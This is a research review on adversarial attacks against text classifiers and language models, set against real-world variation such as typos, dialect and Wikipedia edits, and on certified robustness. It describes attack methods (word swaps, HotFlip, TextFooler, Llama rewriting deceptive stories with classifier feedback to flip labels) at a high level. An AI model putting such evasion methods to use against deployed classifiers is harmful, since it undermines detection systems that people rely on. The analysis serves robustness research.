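Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) ran a larger human check in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They attacked a classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, rewrote whole stories to reverse the classifier's label. It had up to ten attempts per story and received the classifier's confidence after each one. People did the same task for comparison.

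Pfründer and colleagues showed 349 judges a three-sentence summary of each original story and asked them to rate how realistically an original or rewritten version followed from it. Asking for the correct label would have been little use, because people detect lies barely better than chance. The judges rated Llama's rewrites as highly as the originals but rated the human rewrites lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites.

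Llama made 90.6% of the deceptive stories pass as truthful, but only 4.2% of the truthful ones pass as deceptive. Large rewrites can therefore fool a classifier and still satisfy readers, at least when the original story is deceptive. The check was looser than the one Morris and colleagues used, because a rewrite can fit a short summary and still change details. The judges also did not say whether they thought a person had written the text.

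Some of Llama's success came from paraphrasing alone. In a separate run, Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception or giving any feedback. A single paraphrase made the classifier accept 35.4% of the deceptive stories as truthful, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt at a deliberate attack. The classifier had originally labelled all of these stories correctly with at least 80% confidence.

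## Why might attacks miss the variation in real language?

Even if every attacked text kept its meaning and read naturally, attack results could still be a poor guide to how a model handles real users. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An attack searches a set of local edits to a text, such as synonym swaps or a few changed letters.
2. Most of the variation in real language lies outside that set, and the part inside it follows patterns that the attack ignores.
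3. Robustness to the edits in the set does not carry over to variation outside it.

If all three hold, an attack success rate says little about how well a model generalises to the ways people write.

The first premise describes how the programs work, and anyone can check the second by comparing the programs' edits with real text. The third is an empirical claim. A model trained to withstand synonym swaps might get better at reading dialect, get worse, or stay the same. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that work against artificial changes gave little or no consistent improvement on real data. That result is for images, so the claim has to be tested separately on text, using errors and edits that people made.

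### Worst-case error and expected error

Attacks can mislead even about the variation that lies inside the set, because they measure a different quantity from the one users experience. Let S(x) be the set of allowed versions of a text x, including x itself, and let e(x′) be 1 if the model gets version x′ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then, averaging over texts,

worst-case error = average of [ max e(x′) over all x′ in S(x) ]

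expected error = average of [ Σ p(x′ | x) × e(x′) ].

Here p(x′ | x) is the probability that a user would write x′ to express the meaning of x. The worst-case error is the share of texts for which at least one allowed edit causes an error. An attack can underestimate this share but not overestimate it, because its search may miss an edit that causes an error.

Suppose two models sort 100 customer messages, and users could write each message in 1,000 equally likely ways, all in the set.

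| | Messages with any failing version | Failing versions of each | Worst-case error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.08% |
| Model B | 10 | 500 in 1,000 | 10% | 5% |

A perfect attack would succeed eight times as often against Model A as against Model B, but users of Model B would run into about 60 times as many errors.

Under the rules in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ versions. A model that failed on only one in 10¹⁸ of them would still fail on about 10¹³, and a perfect attack would succeed on that review.

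*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a narrow reversal of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each user request in a set, then checked and revised them by hand. They scored each response by its estimated chance of beating one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as the judge. Averaged over all eleven phrasings, Gemma 1.1 7B scored 31.0% and Llama 2 70B scored 29.2%. On the worst phrasing of each request, Llama scored 9.4% and Gemma scored 8.7%. Chance explains some of the drop from average to worst, since the lowest of eleven scores would fall below the average even if phrasing made no consistent difference.

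The worst phrasing also depended on the model. Even models within the Llama family shared a worst phrasing on only 2% of requests. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers should report worst-case performance because users cannot predict which wording will fail. That is a good reason to report it, but worst-case performance does not measure how often users will encounter a failure.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a compromise, tested on images, that requires a model to be right on most perturbations instead of all of them. If "most" means 99%, Model A passes on every message and Model B fails on ten.

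### What substitution cannot reach

An attack that replaces words one for one keeps the number of words and their order, so it misses paraphrases that change either. If it has 50 substitutes for each of the four words in the review "the movie was good", it can produce 51⁴ = 6,765,201 versions, counting the original words. These might include "the film was nice", but they can't include "an enjoyable thriller", which has three words. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, use this example to show that robustness to word swaps does not imply robustness to paraphrase. Increasing the substitutes to 500 per word would raise the total to 63 billion versions without adding any of a different length.

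Sets of typing errors can be just as narrow. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) consider the sentence "you 've seen them a million times" with up to three letters replaced by nearby keys. They count 2,951 versions. That number fits one alternative key for each of the 26 letters, which gives 26 ways to change one letter, 325 to change two and 2,600 to change three. The set excludes errors such as "milion", where the typist leaves a letter out.

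The set also doesn't reflect which features of a dialect or register occur together. It includes both "the flick was satisfactory" and "the flick was great" without distinguishing between them, and an attack picks whichever harms the model's performance more.

The second premise is weaker for attacks that add sentences or paraphrase whole ones, since these make changes that no word swap can. But most of the success rates reported in research on text attacks are for attacks that swap words or characters.

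### Three definitions of robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that language researchers borrowed their idea of robustness from work on images, and that this idea covers only a narrow range of linguistic phenomena. They compare three definitions of robustness.

A model has continuous robustness at a text if it gives the same answer for every point within a distance ε of the text's embeddings. This region contains infinitely many points, and almost none of them correspond to words, so a model can lack this robustness because of an input that nobody could type.

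Discrete robustness concerns only the points in the region that are embeddings of actual words. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness at the same ε, but the reverse is not true. Both definitions can require the model to give the same answer for "good" and "bad", because the region may contain the embeddings of both.

Semantic robustness starts from a linguistic rule instead of a distance. A rule for negation might turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". The model is semantically robust to the rule if

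average of p′ ≥ p − τ,

where p is its performance on the original text, p′ is its performance on the texts that the rule produces, and τ is a small tolerance. If p is 0.90 and τ is 0.05, the model must average at least 0.85 on the new texts.

This definition uses an average instead of the worst case, and it lets the right answer change, so someone has to decide what the right answer is. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use an oracle, an imaginary judge who labels every valid input correctly and rejects anything that does not belong to the task, such as a recipe given to a film-review classifier. In practice, people have to judge the texts, or researchers have to write templates whose labels they know in advance. The distance-based definitions need no judge only because they assume that nearby texts have the same label, and the human studies of attacked texts show how often that assumption fails.

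Semantic robustness is an average over the texts that the rule produces, which may include phrasings that people rarely use and leave out common ones. A semantically robust model may therefore still have a high expected error for users.

### How to prove that no edit will work

An attack can show that a model fails, but a failed attack cannot show that the model is safe. Certified robustness closes this gap with a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the answer. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both build their proofs with interval bound propagation, a method that researchers had already used on image classifiers. In the version by Jia and colleagues, it works as follows:

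1. For each word in the text, take the embeddings of the word and all its allowed substitutes. Record the lowest and highest value of each number in those embeddings. These limits form a box that contains every allowed word.
2. Work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer of the network could take for any point in the boxes. Repeat this layer by layer.
3. At the end, compare the scores for the labels. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of substitutions can change the answer.

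For example, suppose each word has an embedding of just two numbers, a and b, and a one-word review can be "good" (0.8, 0.2), "decent" (0.5, 0.1) or "great" (0.9, 0.3). The box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 for a and from 0.1 to 0.3 for b. If the classifier labels a review positive when 2a − b − 0.5 is above zero, the lowest possible score is

2 × 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2,

so the proof succeeds. The lowest score for an actual word is 0.4, for "decent". The bound is lower because it comes from the corner of the box at (0.5, 0.3), where there is no word.

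This slack can make a proof fail even when the model is robust. If the classifier subtracted 0.8 instead of 0.5, "decent" would still score 0.1, but the bound would be −0.1. The slack also builds up from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too wide to be useful for BERT. Researchers therefore certified only small models this way.

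Training can tighten the bounds. Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets the balance between the two. On IMDB reviews, the resulting models had an after-attack accuracy of 75%. Ordinary training gave 8%, and adding altered texts to the training data gave 35%. The method clearly works inside the set for which its designers built it.

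### Certified training on negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether training with interval bounds also helps a model handle common linguistic constructions. For each setting, they trained 20 small networks of three layers and about 40,000 parameters to classify film reviews. They then tested the networks on negation, mixed sentiment (such as a poor plot in a good film) and sarcasm.

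A program generated some of the test sentences by filling slots in templates with words such as "comedy", "very" and "boring". Others came from a collection that Barnes and colleagues had drawn from existing datasets. The table gives average accuracy with ordinary training and with interval training at an ε of 0.001.

| Phenomenon | Network | Templates, ordinary | Templates, interval | Collected, ordinary | Collected, interval |
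|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Fully connected | 40.3% | 38.5% | 63.0% | 64.6% |
| | Convolutional | 37.5% | 49.5% | 45.5% | 50.8% |
| Mixed sentiment | Fully connected | 47.1% | 29.2% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| | Convolutional | 47.6% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 45.9% |
| Sarcasm | Fully connected | 51.4% | 43.3% | 71.3% | 55.8% |
| | Convolutional | 48.0% | 63.5% | 30.7% | 57.8% |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that interval training left performance about the same or made it worse, but in their table accuracy rose in seven of the twelve comparisons and fell in five. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The convolutional networks improved significantly on negation templates, though only to the level of guessing, and the fully connected networks did significantly worse on mixed-sentiment templates. The safest reading is that interval training had no consistent effect on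 these phenomena, so its benefits did not reliably carry over to them.

The templates represent real language poorly. The fully connected networks lost 18 percentage points on mixed-sentiment templates but gained two on the collected sentences. Some labels are also doubtful. One template labels sentences such as "This comedy movie is not extremely bad" as positive, though few readers would take that as praise. Both sarcasm templates printed in the paper have negative labels. If most of the others do too, a network can score well on sarcasm just by tending to predict "negative". That would help explain why the interval-trained convolutional networks varied so much on sarcasm templates, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points.

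Negation also tests something other than linguistic variation. One speaker's "ain't no good" means the same as another's "isn't any good", so the right answer stays the same. Changing "good" to "not good" reverses the answer. Poor results on negation show that a network has not learned an important part of the language, but not how it would handle two ways of saying the same thing.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's interval training was also mild, with an ε of 0.001 or 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across. A region that small probably contains no word other than the original, whereas Jia and colleagues drew each box around a whole list of substitutes. The experiment therefore tests continuous robustness more than robustness to synonyms.

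Model size and earlier training made a much bigger difference. BERT, with no robust training, scored 79% on the negation templates, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm. TextFooler still fooled BERT on most film reviews, so a model can be very easy to fool with word swaps and yet handle negation far better than small networks trained for robustness. BERT differs from those networks in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that the large amount of text BERT was trained on beforehand matters most. A much deeper recurrent network without that training matched BERT's 90% on ordinary reviews but scored only 58% on negation.

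Training directly on negation helped some networks. After La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added examples of it to the training data, small recurrent networks improved from 48% to 64% on the templates, but the fully connected networks stayed at about 40%.

### What newer proofs cover

Certification has improved since 2019, but many proofs still cover only word swaps. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) limits both the slope of a model's output and how quickly that slope can change. If δ is the change in the input, and M and T are the limits on the slope and on its rate of change, the output can move by at most

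Σ M(j) × |δ(j)| + ½ × Σ T(j, k) × |δ(j)| × |δ(k)|,

where j and k run over the numbers in the input. Training keeps M and T small.

The method that Bouri and colleagues apply to convolutional and recurrent networks only allows each word to be swapped for one of up to eight of its nearest neighbours in the embeddings. The text must keep its length, and they leave word deletion to future work. The allowed changes therefore don't cover a user who drops a word, adds a clause or reorders the sentence.

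Their main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions to be sorted by topic. According to the results table, this is a convolutional network's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, measured on 1,000 questions that the network had already classified correctly. The attack is only one search method and could have missed edits that work, so the figure is not a guarantee.

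The same network classified only 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, compared with 72.6% for a network with ordinary training. Under attack, the ordinary network kept 4.9% of its correct answers. The more robust network would therefore do about nine percentage points worse for people who simply typed in their questions. This reversal is much clearer than the one between Gemma and Llama, and it appears in the method's own test results.

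Other proofs cover more kinds of edits or larger models. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies classifiers against any change within a given edit distance, including insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It uses randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no change within the edit distance can alter it. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing to certify large language models, masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. Smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it works on deep models, but each answer takes many runs.

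Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify typical performance instead of the worst case. They applied random changes to prompts for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The changes altered the prompt's format or added keyboard typos, markup, or invisible and look-alike characters to its text. A prompt counts as certified if the model is guaranteed to answer correctly on at least 90% of its altered versions.

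On average, only 8% to 9% of prompts were certified for format changes, and 9% to 32% for text changes, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues found that random changes tend to push a model's output scores in a consistent direction. Subtracting an estimate of that shift raised the certified shares to 17% to 56% for format changes and 14% to 64% for text changes, but in most cases it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered prompts. This kind of guarantee comes closer to expected error, but a program still makes the changes at random, so they may not match what users do.

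### Would a bigger set solve the problem?

If the set of inputs contained everything that users might write, a worst-case guarantee would cover all of those inputs, and nobody would need to know how often each phrasing occurs. It would also protect people whose problems an average can hide. If 2% of users write in a dialect on which the model always fails, that dialect adds only two percentage points to the expected error, but the model is useless to those users.

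The reply can be made exact. Let q be the share of what users write that falls outside the set. Users meet an error either inside the set, which can happen at most as often as the worst-case error, or outside it, which can happen at most a share q of the time. So

expected error ≤ worst-case error + q.

If the worst-case error is 5% and q is 2%, users will see errors at most 7% of the time. If q is 90%, the bound rises to 95%, which makes it nearly useless.

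*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that making an image classifier more robust to the smallest adversarial changes provably makes it more robust to random noise too. But it warns that worst-case tests cannot measure robustness to real variation when the distance used to build the attacks does not match the way real inputs vary.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much of the variation in text such regions can hold. They trained small networks on two tasks: spotting when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and spotting medical questions. They drew a region around the embedding of each training sentence and tried to prove that the network gave the right answer throughout it. They also used programs to generate thousands of new versions of the sentences and counted how many fell inside any region.

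| Region around each sentence | Machine questions: regions proved | New versions inside | Medical questions: regions proved | New versions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small cube | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube ten times as wide | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

For medical questions, proofs succeeded for almost all of the small cubes, but these cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 new versions. The wider cubes contained far more, but most of their proofs failed. Boxes built around altered versions of each sentence did best overall, and a more precise proof program raised their success rates to 11.69% and 61.57%.

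These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The columns for new versions include every region, whether or not it was proved, so the proofs cover a smaller share of the new versions than the columns show. The new versions also came from some of the same kinds of change that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes, and people's own rewordings may fall further from those boxes.

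Enlarging the set raises the problem of validity again, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a machine. If a region contains that sentence, proving that the system responds the same way throughout the region guarantees a wrong answer to it.

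Edit distance has the same weakness. Turning "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller" takes four word edits, but turning it into "the movie was bad" takes only one. The set of all texts within four edits therefore includes the opposite review, and no accurate classifier could give the same answer for every text in it. A set that covered real variation would have to be defined by meaning, and nobody has a program that judges meaning as reliably as the oracle that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska imagine.

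A second reply is that some attacks uncover shortcuts that can also cause errors on ordinary text. Examples include the link between "nobody" and contradiction and the word matching that Jia and Liang exposed.

The argument from premises does not rule out this use of attacks, because a shortcut is a property of the model and can show up both inside and outside the set. But the attack's success rate does not measure how much the shortcut harms users. To find that out, a developer has to measure the model's errors on unaltered texts, such as true statements that happen to contain "nobody".

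## Does robustness to artificial changes carry over to errors and edits people make?

If robustness to a program's edits carried over to the changes people make, attack results would be useful even for variation that no attack produces. Spelling is the cleanest test of this, because researchers can collect real misspellings and compare them with generated ones.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared how artificial changes and human errors affect translation into English. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German errors from Wikipedia and learners' writing, and the Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers. They listed the wrong forms found for each word, then replaced each listed word in a set of TED talks with one of its wrong forms. This changed about 40% of the French and German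 words and half of the Czech ones.

They also made synthetic errors, such as swapping two letters in a word, hitting a neighbouring key, or scrambling all the letters. The table gives results for a system trained on clean text that builds each word's embedding from its characters. The scores are BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

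| Text to translate | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.5 | 34.8 | 26.0 |
| Real errors | 17.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Two letters swapped in each word | 10.5 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| One wrong key in each word | 8.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| All letters scrambled | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Real errors did less damage than synthetic ones, but they also affected fewer words, so the table doesn't show that each real error is less harmful. Real errors lowered Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting a spellchecker's first suggestion for each mistake raised it only to 25.0. In Czech, the spellchecker made the score slightly worse.

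### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

Belinkov and Bisk then trained the same system on text containing errors. These are the French results:

| Errors in the training text | Unaltered | Scrambled | Wrong keys | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled letters and wrong keys | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
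| Real errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error worked well against that kind but hardly at all against the others. Training on synthetic errors barely changed the score on real errors, and the German and Czech results look similar. Training on a mix of all three kinds gave the best average score.

The score of 36.0 for training on real errors probably overstates how well the system would handle a new writer's errors. The errors in the training and test texts came from the same list, so the system could learn which word a particular misspelling stands for. A new writer would make some misspellings that are not on the list.

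That training also lowered the score on ordinary text the most, from 42.5 to 28.8, probably because the program replaced every listed word throughout the training text, so the system never saw those words spelled correctly. Training on scrambled letters lowered the score much less, perhaps because a system that has learned to ignore the order of letters can still read them in the right order.

To find out why synthetic errors had not helped, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors. In 34%, the writer had spelled a word as it sounds ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem"), and in another 32%, the writer had left out a letter ("erfaren" for "erfahren"). The synthetic methods could produce either kind only by accident.

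### A better mix of random errors

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tried again with a wider mix. They deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters at random, with a 10% chance of each per word, and left the other 60% of words alone. The system never trained on real errors. The German results depend heavily on how many words contain a real misspelling:

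| Words misspelled in the test | Ordinary training | Training with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

When 39% of words were misspelled, the highest rate, training on random errors recovered half of the points lost in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It changed scores on clean text by less than one point. But few people misspell that many words. At a rate of 2.4%, misspellings lowered the score by only 1.5 points, and the training recovered 0.2 points.

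Most of the improvement came from training on text with missing letters. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of the training errors, the score at the highest error rate fell from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps hardly changed it. Training on replaced letters alone gave 12.0, slightly worse than ordinary training. This fits the earlier finding that writers often omit letters. Synthetic errors can therefore help with real ones, but only if they include the kinds of mistakes people make.

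The benefit did not extend to social media. On Reddit posts, the score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. These posts differ from edited text mainly in their new words and names, borrowings from other languages, grammar and emoticons, and misspellings are not especially common in them. Some of their spellings are also far from the standard ones. For example, French speakers deliberately shorten "catholique" to "catho", which takes five deletions. Karpukhin and colleagues call this result preliminary because they tried few kinds of noise, but training on more randomly dropped letters would not teach a system what an unfamiliar slang word means.

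### How a typing error changes the tokens

An ordinary typing error, like a character attack, can break a word into several tokens. A tokenizer might store "soundtrack" as one token but split "soundtrakc" into "sound", "tra", "k" and "c", so one slip replaces a single token in the model's input with four.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect for five tokenizer families in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. They also report that character noise disturbs the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion at the same rate. This gap is larger partly because one rate is counted per character and the other per word. Corrupting 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), whereas deleting 10% of words removes 10% of them.

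The damage to performance follows the same pattern. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, nine embedding models kept 87% to 89% of their usual score when a program deleted 10% of the words, and 51% to 63% when it replaced 10% of the characters.

To test whether tokenization was responsible, Tao and colleagues trained four models in the same way, one of which reads single characters and so has no words to split. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its score, while the other three kept 49% to 55%. All four performed about equally well when words were missing. Tokenization therefore explains only part of the damage, since the character-level model still lost 30% of its score.

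The number of altered tokens is also not enough to predict the harm, since losing the word "not" matters more than misspelling it. For the same number of altered tokens, word edits moved a sentence's embedding about three times as far as character edits did.

This mechanism helps explain why character attacks are so effective, but it applies equally to someone typing in a hurry.

### Typing errors and recent language models

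Models of similar size can differ greatly in how well they handle typos. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) gave 500 voice-assistant requests to 41 open models with at most 9 billion parameters, asking them to pick the user's intent from a list of 60. Among the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text, random typos lowered scores by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points.

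Accuracy on clean text did not predict this loss. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 62.4% on clean text and lost 1.3 points. With typos, they scored about 60% and 61%. Ganesh and colleagues tested only one random set of typos, so the exact order of the models could change on another run.

Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Putting the text in lower case did not change the score of any of the 28 models, probably because the requests were already in lower case.

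Typing errors are different in Japanese because people usually type a word's sound in Roman letters, and software converts it into Japanese script. Typing "sanka" gives the word for "participation", but the typo "sanak" gives a meaningless string that shares no characters with that word. The software may also convert the right sound into the wrong word, since "sanka" can mean "oxidation" too.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) simulated five such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average accuracy of 11 models.

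| Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Right sound, wrong word | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of letters and digits | 61.0% |

Choosing the wrong word had almost no effect on performance, even when the result looked absurd. One question about game consoles began "As of original sin 2024" instead of "As of 2024", because the two phrases sound alike in Japanese, and the model still answered correctly. The rest of the question usually made the meaning clear. The last two types of error can only affect Roman letters and digits, so they may have changed little in some questions.

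In Japanese, a typing slip passes through conversion software before it reaches the model, so the resulting error depends as much on the software as on the slip. An English-language test that only replaces letters would miss this pattern.

### What different changes do inside a model

Two changes to a text can do similar damage to a model's output while affecting its internal processing differently. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of change to Wikipedia text and recorded the effects inside small versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 (up to about 1.5 billion parameters).

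Keyboard typos disrupted GPT-2's output almost as much as random characters did. With 5% of characters changed, GPT-2's continuation differed from its usual output by 0.51 for typos and 0.54 for random characters, on a scale where 0 means identical. For a model that reads tokens, a neighbouring key seems to be nearly as disruptive as any other wrong character. This gives some support for using random errors to represent typing slips, but not phonetic misspellings.

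At high rates, replacing tokens with random ones increased the number of independent directions in which GPT-2's internal vectors vary, while typos reduced it in the early layers. Replacing words with synonyms disturbed the output less than replacing them with random words. These differences suggest that a model could learn to cope with one kind of change and remain weak against another, but Chan and colleagues did not train any models to test this.

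They also compared random changes with a version of HotFlip, the gradient attack that changed "mood" to "mooP". Both methods replaced tokens at the same positions, but HotFlip's replacements disrupted the output more in all six models. The gap between an attack and random noise therefore comes partly from which replacements the attack uses, not only from how many tokens it changes or where they are.

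### Real edits to Wikipedia

Misspellings are only a small part of the changes people make to a text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested models on whole revisions by Wikipedia's editors, which include rewording, added facts, cuts and occasional vandalism. They started with benchmarks of questions about Wikipedia passages and replaced each passage with a later version from the article's history. They kept a question only if its reference answers still appeared in the new passage.

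They began with 16 encoder models, the family that includes BERT, which answer by marking a span of the passage. On the original SQuAD, no model's F1 fell by more than 1.0% of its value. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer, the largest overall fall was 1.52%. One model's F1 fell by 3.06% on the answerable questions, the largest fall in any group of questions. Some models improved on the unanswerable questions.

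These losses are much smaller than those TextFooler caused in BERT. The tasks differ, and Wikipedia's editors, unlike TextFooler, were not searching for edits that make a model fail.

The kind of edit made little difference to whether the models failed, but its position mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the answerable cases where every encoder stayed correct, compared with 34.5% of cases where at least one encoder went wrong. Copy-editing appeared in more than 40% of the failures, which suggests that better writing is not always easier for a model to read.

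Most of the failures were genuine. Wu and colleagues had people answer the questions in 210 of the SQuAD 2.0 cases that an encoder got wrong, and people still found the right answer in 86% of them. By comparison, human reviewers accepted at most half of the attacked texts they read for Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

Some real edits resemble attacks. One passage listed notable graduates of the University of Chicago, and the question asked which chief executive of Goldman Sachs had studied there. An editor added more names, including a former chief operating officer of the same bank. GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 then gave that person's name instead of the right one. Jia and Liang had fooled earlier models with the same kind of near match, so the weakness their attack exposed can also cause errors on text that nobody wrote to mislead a model.

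### Why the selected sets exaggerate the problem

Wu and colleagues also built two harder test sets from the encoders' failures. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7.79% of its score on the set from SQuAD and 6.22% on the set from SQuAD 2.0. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, lost 28.28% on the second. The researchers chose the questions for being difficult, so these figures are not estimates of how often an edit will cause an error in everyday use.

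Such a choice can strongly affect the result. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on both the old and new versions of a text, but four questions have gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but if a researcher keeps only the four questions that went wrong, accuracy falls from 100% on the old version to 0% on the new one.

Another step in building the harder sets also shifted the results in the same direction. For each pair of versions, a program checked which order produced more failures among the encoders and labelled the first version in that order the "original". Because the order depends on the result, the "changed" text is sometimes the older version.

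GPT-4o was not used in the selection, so its losses show that some edits that cause errors in encoders also cause errors in a stronger model. But those losses were measured on questions that at least one encoder had failed. When Wu and colleagues ran other large language models on the unselected sets, most lost less than 1.3%, and two results improved slightly. Only Falcon-7B lost much more, 5.38% on SQuAD 2.0.

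### Could the edits have changed the right answer?

The largest losses were on other benchmarks, where Wu and colleagues did not select for failures. Across 13 open models, the average loss was 3.89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 11% to 13% on three sets of questions that people had written to defeat earlier models. The average loss was 22.24% on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that natural edits seriously impair such reasoning.

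At least part of the loss has a simpler explanation. The filter checks only that the old answer still appears somewhere in the passage, which is a weak test for arithmetic questions.

Suppose a report on a football game mentions field goals of 35 and 25 yards and a half-time score of 10–7. A question asks how many yards longer the first field goal was than the second, and the answer is 10. An editor then corrects the first distance to 38 yards. The right answer is now 13, but "10" still appears in the half-time score, so the question passes the filter. The benchmark therefore marks the correct answer, 13, as wrong.

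Nobody knows how often this happened, because the human check covered only SQuAD 2.0. Wikipedia edits often update facts or add details, and both can change a count or a difference. The results also vary widely between models, from a loss of 7.83% for one small Llama model to 43.23% for an even smaller one. Until someone checks the answers by hand, the DROP figure mixes models' mistakes with outdated answers and is weak evidence about either.

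### Training for real edits

Wu and colleagues then retrained six encoders on their usual data plus more than 5,000 passages with real edits. The table gives F1 on the harder set from the original SQuAD.

| Model | Original passages, before → after | Edited passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 → 86.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 |
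| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 → 90.9 | 78.8 → 81.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 |

Four of the six models improved on edited passages and two got worse. On the set from SQuAD 2.0, all six improved, by 1.5 to 4.5 points. On each set, however, five of the six models scored lower on the original passages than before.

Wu and colleagues also tried training the encoders on 13 kinds of synthetic changes, including random letter errors, simulated scanning errors, deleted words and words replaced with synonyms. This generally made the encoders better at handling real edits, and sometimes helped more than training on real edits did. DistilBERT, the weakest model, improved the most.

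This appears to contradict Belinkov and Bisk, but the experiments differ in important ways. Wu and colleagues added altered passages to the ordinary training data instead of replacing it, started with models already trained on large amounts of text, and used far more varied synthetic changes. Karpukhin and colleagues likewise got better results by mixing more kinds of error with clean text.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the test sets consist of questions that the original encoders had failed. A retrained model makes somewhat different mistakes, so it would probably answer some of those questions correctly even if the new training data had taught it nothing about edits. Retraining each model on the ordinary data with a different random starting point would show how large that effect is.

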